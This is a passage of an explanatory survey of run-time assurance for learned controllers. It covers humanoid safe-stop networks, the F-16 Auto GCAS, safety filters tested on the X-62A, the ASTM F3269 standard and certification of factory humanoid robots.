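*Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value* (2026) adds this choice. When a stop command arrives, two networks estimate whether the robot can still stop safely. One learned from the outcomes of the stop policy, and the other from a reach-avoid calculation, as in *Agile But Safe*. The stop policy takes over only if both networks predict success. Otherwise, the robot goes into damping. Suppose each network wrongly approves 10 percent of the stops that would fail and wrongly rejects 5 percent of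 those that would succeed. If their errors are independent, together they approve only 1 percent of the stops that would fail, but they reject almost 10 percent of those that would succeed, and the robot falls instead. Errors in two networks that read the same sensors are likely to overlap, which would shrink both effects.

Damping protects a falling robot poorly. In SafeFall's simulations, a robot in damping mode struck its head or hands in 56 percent of falls, compared with 0.7 percent under the protective policy. A protective policy could replace damping as the last resort.

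The stop layer leaves the task policy unmodified and works with a different one without retraining. SafeFall's predictor did need retraining when Meng and colleagues switched to a walking controller with a different gait, and so did the flip predictor in VAPS. Those predictors estimate what the task policy is about to do, while the stop layer's networks estimate what the backup can do from the current state, which doesn't depend on how the robot got there. An engineer who expects to replace the task policy frequently therefore has a good reason to build the switching rule around the backup.

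### Pulling up before the ground

According to *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, a page by the US Air Force Research Laboratory, 75 percent of fatal F-16 accidents involve a pilot flying a working aircraft into the ground, for example after losing consciousness or misjudging height. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) is a safety option for this one hazard, with the human pilot as the base policy.

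The system continually predicts the aircraft's path, including a recovery manoeuvre, and compares it with a stored map of the terrain. If waiting any longer would leave too little height to recover, the system rolls the aircraft upright, pulls up and then returns control to the pilot. The height it needs depends on speed and dive angle. In one dive that Fighter Sweep describes, the recovery began at 8,760 feet and 652 knots while an instructor was telling the student pilot to pull up.

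Auto GCAS starts the recovery only when impact is imminent, as DefenceTalk reports from the flight-test team. This limits false alarms, because an attentive pilot who is flying low on purpose will normally have pulled up by then. The pilot can also override the system, according to Defence Blog. An override makes sense when the base policy is a person who may have information the computer lacks. It would be a poor design for a learned policy, which could override the backup because of the same error that made the backup necessary.

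Air Combat Command reports that the system had made 1,670 automatic recoveries over 103 flights without a failure by the time the laboratory finished its development tests in 2010. If the recoveries were independent, the failure rate under test conditions was below 0.18 percent, with 95 percent confidence. One Air Force analysis estimated that each dollar spent on the system would save 65 dollars' worth of aircraft.

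F-16s began flying with the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) in 2014, and more than 600 had it by 2016. The Air Force Research Laboratory credits it with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. The F-35 received the technology in 2019. *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system* (Air Education and Training Command, 2026) documents maintenance on the F-16 version in March 2026.

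A single incident can be convincing evidence that a backup system works. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Fruits of Labor* describes a pilot from an allied country who lost consciousness during a training manoeuvre. The system rolled the aircraft upright, and the pilot survived. It very probably prevented a crash, because an unconscious pilot couldn't have pulled up. The evidence is weaker when the pilot was awake and might have recovered a second later.

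A count of saves can't establish how much the system lowers the accident rate, because it leaves out false alarms and any crashes that the system failed to prevent. There is also no control group. The Air Force installed the software on aircraft with compatible digital computers, so F-16s with and without it may differ in age, missions and pilots. The list of saves therefore can't confirm the laboratory's estimate that Auto GCAS can prevent 98 percent of these ground collisions. Even if the estimate is right, the system doesn't address the quarter of F-16 deaths that have other causes.

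The conditions are also unusually favourable because the ground doesn't move, engineers know how an F-16 responds to its controls, and they designed the recovery manoeuvre by hand. Even so, Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* describes almost three decades of joint research with the laboratory and NASA. The record is good evidence that a safety option can work for years when its recoverable set is easy to compute, but it is little evidence of whether a learned backup can protect a robot from moving people and unfamiliar objects.

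### Learned pilots on the X-62A

The X-62A VISTA is a modified F-16 that can fly under the control of experimental software. *A survey of air combat behavior modeling using machine learning* (2024) describes a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA that began with a simulated dogfighting tournament between agents from eight companies. The programme's developers later installed a learned agent on the X-62A, which flew several missions against simulated opponents. One team trained a new kind of neural network to fly the aircraft within six months, according to *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025). The same paper notes that the aircraft doesn't test agents with real-world sensors or uncooperative opponents.

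Flight tests like these rely on more than one safety layer. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022) describes precautions for testing a neural network controller with a safety layer on either the X-62A or a Learjet. A human pilot flies the aircraft into and out of the test range. During the test, the aircraft stays between a minimum and a maximum altitude, which rules out hitting the ground, and it flies only in good visibility. The team plans and simulates every scenario beforehand. These precautions protect the crew, but they also keep the aircraft away from many states in which the safety layer would have to act, so an uneventful flight is weak evidence that the layer works.

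*Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) tests the layer more directly, in simulation. A controller trained by reinforcement learning flew a detailed model of the X-62A towards another aircraft, and a filter changed the controller's commands to avoid a collision. The paper uses a filter rather than a cautious backup controller because a filter can keep more of the desired flight path.

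A filter of the same type flew on the real aircraft in September 2024. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) reports that it passed all 14 test points, including some where the pilot deliberately tried to break the safety limits. Such a pilot may be a harder test than a competent learned policy, but a learned policy can fail in ways a pilot wouldn't think to try. Also, 14 successes are compatible with a failure rate of almost 20 percent.

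### A standard for run-time assurance

Aviation engineers call this general approach run-time assurance. It has had its own standard, ASTM International's F3269, since 2017. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) lists two editions. The title of the first limits it to unmanned aircraft, while the title of the 2021 edition refers to aircraft systems in general and uses the term "run-time assurance".

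The standard is for aircraft with functions too complex to verify by the usual methods. The developer lets the complex function operate within limits, and a monitor switches to a recovery function before the aircraft leaves them. As in Simplex, the developer mainly has to show that the monitor and the recovery function work, and following the standard isn't enough to show this.

*Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) presents a stop function for a factory humanoid behind a light curtain, a row of beams that detects anyone who steps through. If a person crosses the beams or presses the emergency stop, the robot has to come to a balanced standstill and stay still until an operator resets it. The robot also has its own laser-based obstacle stop, but the study leaves this out of its safety case because nobody has established how reliable or independent it is.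 A learned safety option would have the same problem, so it might prevent accidents for years before it could count towards certification.
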